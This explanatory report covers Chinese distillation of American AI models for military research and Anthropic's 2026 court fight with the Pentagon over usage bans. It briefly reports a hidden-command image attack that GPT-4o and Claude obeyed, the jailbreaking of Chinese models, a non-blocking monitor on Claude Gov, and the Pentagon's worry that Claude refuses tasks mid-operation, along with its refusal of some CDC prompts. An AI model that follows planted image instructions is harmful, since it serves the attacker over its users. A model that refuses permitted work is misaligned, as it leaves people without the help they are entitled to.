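Zuckerberg does want to hold China back by other means, and argued in an August essay that the United States should keep its export controls on advanced chips, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. In the same essay, he argued that barring foreign open models from America was no solution. He also defended distillation, which has let Chinese researchers draw on models whose weights they never had.

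### How distillation works

To distil a model, a researcher sends a large set of questions or documents to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves its replies. The researcher then trains a smaller model, the student, to give similar replies to the same inputs, and tests it on inputs it hasn't seen. If the teacher's replies include its reasoning steps, the student can learn from those as well as from the answers, which helps most in mathematics, logic and programming.

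Most distillation is harmless. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and that academics routinely distil commercial models for research. The objection is to distillation that breaks the terms of the original model's developer, which Cheung (2026) calls adversarial distillation in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers to build competing models from its outputs and requires approval for national security uses.

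An American experiment shows how few resources it can take to copy a large model's ability at one narrow task. In *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, Su and McMillan (2023) wanted a model that could describe a piece of code in one sentence, so that programmers would not have to send their code to OpenAI. In June 2023 they gave GPT-3.5 about 2.15 million pieces of public Java code, each with the same one-line request, and kept the answers. Human judges preferred GPT-3.5's descriptions to those written by programmers in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the answers made good training data. The model they recommended training on them has 350 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and runs on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It could imitate GPT-3.5 on this task but could not do much else.

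The 2.15 million answers would have cost less than $1,000 at OpenAI's price that summer of about $0.002 per thousand tokens, assuming 225 tokens for each piece of code and its description.

### The military papers

Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation published their review of Chinese distillation research at the end of July 2026. Cheung, of Jamestown, had analysed more than 60 papers, and Reuters added about two dozen cases linked to the military. The total of more than 80 papers and patents covers distillation by military and security researchers in general, so it is not a count of thefts from American companies. Some of the best examples concern other models. For instance, the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could carry it, and Reuters does not identify that model as American. Cheung thinks that most of the work on public security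 distils Chinese models.

Three papers do name an American teacher:

| Researchers | Teacher | Purpose of the student |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Summarising source code |
| North University of China | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Classifying text from social media |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Step-by-step reasoning |

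The first paper, *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is the most clearly military. You, Liu and their colleagues all belong to the unit that would not trust outside models with classified information. Reuters calls it an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, but Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which holds the unit numbers beginning with 96. They used example output from GPT-3.5 to train an open-source model of 350 million parameters, and found it comparable to GPT-3.5 at summarizing code.

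The unit's abstract follows Su and McMillan's nearly sentence for sentence, down to the size of the student model. Su and McMillan had also released GPT-3.5's answers as a public dataset, so the unit may have trained its model on answers the two Americans had collected in Indiana two years earlier, without ever opening an OpenAI account. This is an inference from the abstracts, and the unit may have gathered its own answers. If the inference is right, blocking Chinese users could not have stopped the project. It would also explain an oddity in the Reuters account, in which the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code. An organisation that refused to show its code to OpenAI would more sensibly have trained a model on summaries of public code and then run that model on its own code.

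North University of China has close links to the weapons industry but is not part of the PLA. Its researchers used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, inexpensive model, to write artificial training examples for a text classifier, which they proposed using to monitor social media and moderate content. Facebook runs similar classifiers, but in China they would also be used for censorship, which is a better reason for Anthropic to object than any military use so far.

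The Xidian team had InstructGPT answer each question in eight ways and corrected the weaker answers by hand, so that the student model would learn from good reasoning. Cheung also reports that Chinese researchers hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. That experiment tested for weaknesses and did not train a student model, but it is further evidence that researchers with military interests could access closed American models.

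Anthropic, whose limits on the American military's use of its models led to a separate dispute, told Reuters that it does not provide commercial access to Claude in China or to firms that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. It also said that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI did not respond.

China's foreign ministry and the PLA did not respond to the review either. Beijing has rejected the wider American accusations about distillation as AI "hegemonism" and replied that American firms have done similar things. The comparison is fair as far as the technique goes, but it isn't a defense against the complaint that Chinese users gained access by breaking the terms. Some Chinese scholars don't dispute that complaint. Cheung cites a legal scholar at Xiangtan University who found the clauses against distillation in the terms of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini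 practically unenforceable, because copyright protects how something is expressed and not what it can do. The scholar proposed that Beijing let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a fixed fee, whether or not the owners agree.

### The licence and the closed server compared

Meta's ban on military use did not hinder the ChatBIT team. They could download a complete general-purpose model without an account, a false name or a foreign payment card, and retrain it as often as they liked.

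To use Claude, a researcher in China has to appear to be somewhere else, pay from abroad and risk losing the account halfway through, which is more a nuisance than a barrier. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a Fudan University (2026) commentary. A university group that needs a few thousand examples is far harder to spot. Even a very large collection doesn't prove who is behind it, since the 2.15 million identical requests from Notre Dame, where Su and McMillan work, would have looked the same if a PLA unit had sent them from a rented American address.

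Still, Anthropic could see the 16 million exchanges and close the accounts, whereas Meta could not monitor or cut off use of models that people had downloaded. Keeping a model on the company's servers also limits what people can get by evading its restrictions. Unit 96941 ended up with a model that writes one-sentence descriptions of code, and North University with a classifier. Such models may be enough for a military that wants one specific tool on an isolated network.

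Neither companies that release model weights, such as Meta, nor companies that keep them private, such as Anthropic, can take back what users have already obtained. Anthropic can ban a user, but the user can still keep and share saved answers, just as someone who has downloaded Llama can keep and share the model.

The capabilities of American models can also reach the Chinese military through a Chinese company. CNAS (2026) argues that distillation by commercial laboratories already serves China's security apparatus, because the apparatus has adopted models from DeepSeek and others. A PLA institute that downloads such a model gets whatever its developer learned from American models, without using an American server. It is hard to know how much that is. Cheung cites a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences that broke through several Chinese models' safeguards and asked about their origin.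 Qwen-Max replied that it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 replied that OpenAI had created it. These replies are weaker evidence of distillation than they seem, because a model can pick up such statements from the many chatbot transcripts on the web. Moonshot has denied that it built Kimi K3 by distillation.

The American models in these papers are old. InstructGPT dates from January 2022, GPT-3.5 from later that year, and Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. Cheung estimates that one to two years pass between an experiment and its publication in a Chinese journal, and concludes that the papers show the minimum the PLA can do. That is plausible, but the delay also makes it hard to tell whether the companies' controls have improved. OpenAI began blocking requests from China to its developer service only in July 2024, so some of the experiments may have been run before it did much to block access.

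Military researchers also have less need to distil American models than they did then. They can distil DeepSeek's V4, which is much better than GPT-3.5, as much as they like, even on classified code. Creating a false account to use an American model is worth the trouble only for work that Chinese models still do noticeably worse.

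## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it willingly sold the model to the American military. Unlike the Chinese developers, it negotiated limits directly with its own country's armed forces and publicly refused to drop them. Much of the story is on record because Anthropic went to court. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts before ruling on 27 August.

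### Claude on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. Its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

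Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than the public. By January 2026 these allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always excluded "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The latter roughly means weapons that choose and attack people without a human decision.

Lin found that these two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. With the public version of Claude, the company can detect harmful requests and sometimes block them. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that gives each request a risk score but cannot block any, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot change a copy of the model or shut it down once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

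Although Claude is a closed model, Anthropic had about as little view of how it was used on a classified network as Alibaba has when a PLA unit runs Qwen. Unlike Alibaba, however, Anthropic knew whom to hold to its terms, because the contractors whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to them. The Pentagon also needed Anthropic to train and deliver each new version, since an installed copy does not improve, whereas anyone can usually download the next Qwen.

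### The "all lawful uses" term

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

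Under such a clause the Pentagon must still obey the law, but the supplier can't forbid anything the law allows. This matters most where the law is old or unclear, because the government's lawyers interpret it first, often in secret, and a supplier that disagrees with them has no contract term to cite.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over the two bans by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. On surveillance, Amodei said AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials can already buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of them into individual profiles. On weapons, Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon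 move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy said, in an account the government did not dispute, that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But Hegseth also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that they would never hold a veto over it. He did not claim that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

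He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, Hegseth said, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The act is the closest American counterpart to the mobilisation powers in Chinese law, though a company can challenge its use before an independent judge. Anthropic could have cited the act's regulations, which let a supplier reject an order if the customer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. The government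 could have replied that a usage policy is not a term of sale, or that Anthropic had already changed its policy for the Pentagon once. No court had to decide, because the government never invoked the act.

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the Pentagon's systems and the second implied that the Pentagon couldn't do without it. Lin later counted this against the government.

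Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its bookkeeping. The government later conceded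 that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose such a ban.

Michael signed a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth made formal determinations under two procurement laws on 3 March. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work.

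Civilian agencies moved even faster, with the State Department, the Treasury and the government's central purchasing agency beginning to cut off Claude within days of Trump's post. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the consequences of dealing with it. Anthropic estimated that the full measures, if they stood, would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### The two arguments about reliability

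The Pentagon's best argument is that if a headquarters has planned around Claude and the model declines a task during an operation, people could die before anyone finds a substitute. This could happen even if Anthropic meant no harm. No army would want to ask a company for permission while under fire, but Michael declared that in a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans.

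It can also be unclear what such bans cover. If Claude ranked targets from drone video and an officer approved each in two seconds, lawyers could disagree about whether this was autonomous warfare. Anthropic would have a say in the answer under its own terms but not under the Pentagon's clause. If ten suppliers each set two bans of their own, planners would have to know all twenty, and any supplier could change its bans in the next contract. Unlike a president who misuses a weapon, Anthropic's leaders cannot be voted out.

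In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) put the point moderately for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that "operational uncertainty" arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's case also rests on reliability. It had trained and tested Claude and judged that the model would make mistakes in the two excluded tasks. A customer that ignores this judgment gets a less reliable weapon, even if its contract allows the use. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and in advance, so the Pentagon could plan around them or buy elsewhere. The limits could not interrupt an operation, because the company had no way to enforce them from outside.

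That last point answers the fear of a remote shutdown but not the fear that the model will refuse a request. Anthropic trains the model to decline some requests, and that training stays in the model wherever it is installed. The Pentagon tests each version before installing it, but nobody can test every request a commander might make. Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic fixed the problem with the agency. Lin found no evidence that Claude's government customers had complained about its performance outside the negotiations.

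### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two procurement laws go to different courts. Judge Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and to the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. She suspended all three measures on 26 March and ruled against them in August.

Under section 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, such as malicious code, but not open disagreements about contract terms. On that reading, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on a clause.

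The government's factual case had also weakened. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither, and the government produced nothing to rebut it. By the summer the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that the remaining issue was a lack of trust, which the government attributed to Anthropic's hostility in the press.

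She therefore found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written in the memo that the risk grew as Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", whereas no one had called Anthropic's two bans a security risk in the two years they had been in place. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

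She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. It had to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but there was no sign that it had done either. The regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Anthropic should also have had notice and a chance to reply first.

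On this last point Lin relied on an 18 August decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which held that the Pentagon owed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice before listing it as a Chinese military company. Lin reasoned that if a company under that suspicion was entitled to notice, so was an American contractor with a Top Secret clearance.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. Everyone agreed that it could end the relationship and choose another supplier by ordinary means.

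### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go straight to the D.C. Circuit. The court's *Order* (2026) of 8 April left the designation in force while the case continued. The judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (the war with Iran), and weighed this against the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company.

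At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented.

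The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that, read with the words before it, "manipulate" requires a bad motive. Katsas disagreed and used the dictionary sense of arranging, operating or controlling something. Under that reading, Anthropic's training of Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulation, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than a risk, and added that the court did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

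The majority also accepted the refusals at the health agency, and an occasion on which Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms, as evidence that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That occasion may be the incident that Lin thought unimportant, in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Press reports that Anthropic filed with the court identify that operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Lin noted that the company did nothing to stop the use and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to it.

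The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after installation. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Supply chain act of 2018 |
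| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Had to come first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on almost every claim | The exclusion stands |

Both readings of the statutes can be right, because Congress worded the two laws differently. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions on the other law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile, since both courts were explaining the same secretary's decisions in the same week. The D.C. Circuit saw a customer dropping a supplier over a contract term, but Lin thought a customer with only that motive would have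 ended the contract quietly.

Henderson's dissent is closer to Lin's reading. She wrote that the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of ..." as this kind of risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Unlike a saboteur, who depends on the customer not knowing, a supplier that announces its limits lets the customer decide whether to buy.

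Under the majority's reading, every leading developer manipulates its product, because each trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must still find that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would not be enough, but the majority deferred heavily to the secretary on such findings. Training is also the only restraint that stays in a model on an isolated network, so a developer that sells to the Pentagon now takes a legal risk by using its most durable restraint.

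### The rehearing request and the Pentagon's use of Claude

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that Congress had aimed the law at "hostile foreign actors" and that the panel had stretched it to presumptively cover any company with a government contract, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise objects that the panel relied on a dictionary although Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

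The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote. Another appeals court has paused the government's appeal against Lin's preliminary order, at both sides' request.

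It is unclear how much of the Pentagon still uses Claude. The department began removing it earlier this year, and its 180-day period for doing so ended at the beginning of September. But Steptoe reported in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban widely to contractors. The status of the contracts is also unclear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled them, but the government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not ended.

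The military did not stop using Claude at once. The Wall Street Journal reported that commanders used it in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in the spring. Civilian agencies can still buy Anthropic's products, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling covers only Pentagon work.

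### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes" and refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and on human control of weapons. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added a clause under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

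OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared engineers involved. If that works as described, OpenAI has weaker contract wording than Anthropic had but can see more of what the Pentagon does with the models. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He may have been biased, since he runs a rival company that had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, but outsiders cannot check who is right without seeing the classified system.

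Elon Musk's xAI went further. Axios reported in February that the company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for its Grok models on classified systems, and mentioned no exceptions of the kind Anthropic wanted.

Google followed in April with a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information. The contract reportedly covers Anthropic's two concerns, but only by stating that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions and commits the company to adjusting its safety filters at the government's request.

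Google once took a harder line than Anthropic. In 2017 it joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify people and vehicles in drone video. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 the company told staff it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

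Leaving Maven did Google little harm, since the government did not blacklist it. But Maven continued with other suppliers, mainly the software company Palantir, whose Maven system later used Claude. In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* likens Anthropic's dispute to the tensions over Maven, but Google's staff wanted the company to leave military work altogether, while Anthropic wanted to keep nearly all of its military work.

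OpenAI also prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it removed those words from its policy. Meta opened Llama to the American military in November 2024.

### What Anthropic kept and lost

Anthropic did not give up its two bans. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out, but the government neither prosecuted it nor compelled it to supply an unrestricted model. Amodei published the refusal, gave interviews and sued the secretary of war, and a federal judge ruled that punishing this speech was illegal. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former military leaders and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic. A company in China would be unlikely to get such a ruling or such support.

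CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The government pointed out in court that the company's revenue and valuation had kept rising, but Lin replied that this was after she had suspended most of the measures. A smaller company with fewer civilian customers might not have survived long enough to get a ruling.

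The bans restrained the Pentagon much less than one might expect from the dispute over them. While the Pentagon used Claude under these bans, Anthropic could not have told whether anyone was breaking them. The Pentagon can now use models from OpenAI, xAI or Google for anything it considers lawful, except what those companies' contracts and filters prevent. Anthropic's refusal may have helped get the surveillance clause into OpenAI's contract, because OpenAI added it while the dispute was in the news and its critics were comparing the two deals. Like Anthropic's bans, that clause depends on the Pentagon keeping its word.

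If the full D.C. Circuit sides with Anthropic, the company will be able to compete for Pentagon work again, but the Pentagon can still choose suppliers that accept "all lawful uses".
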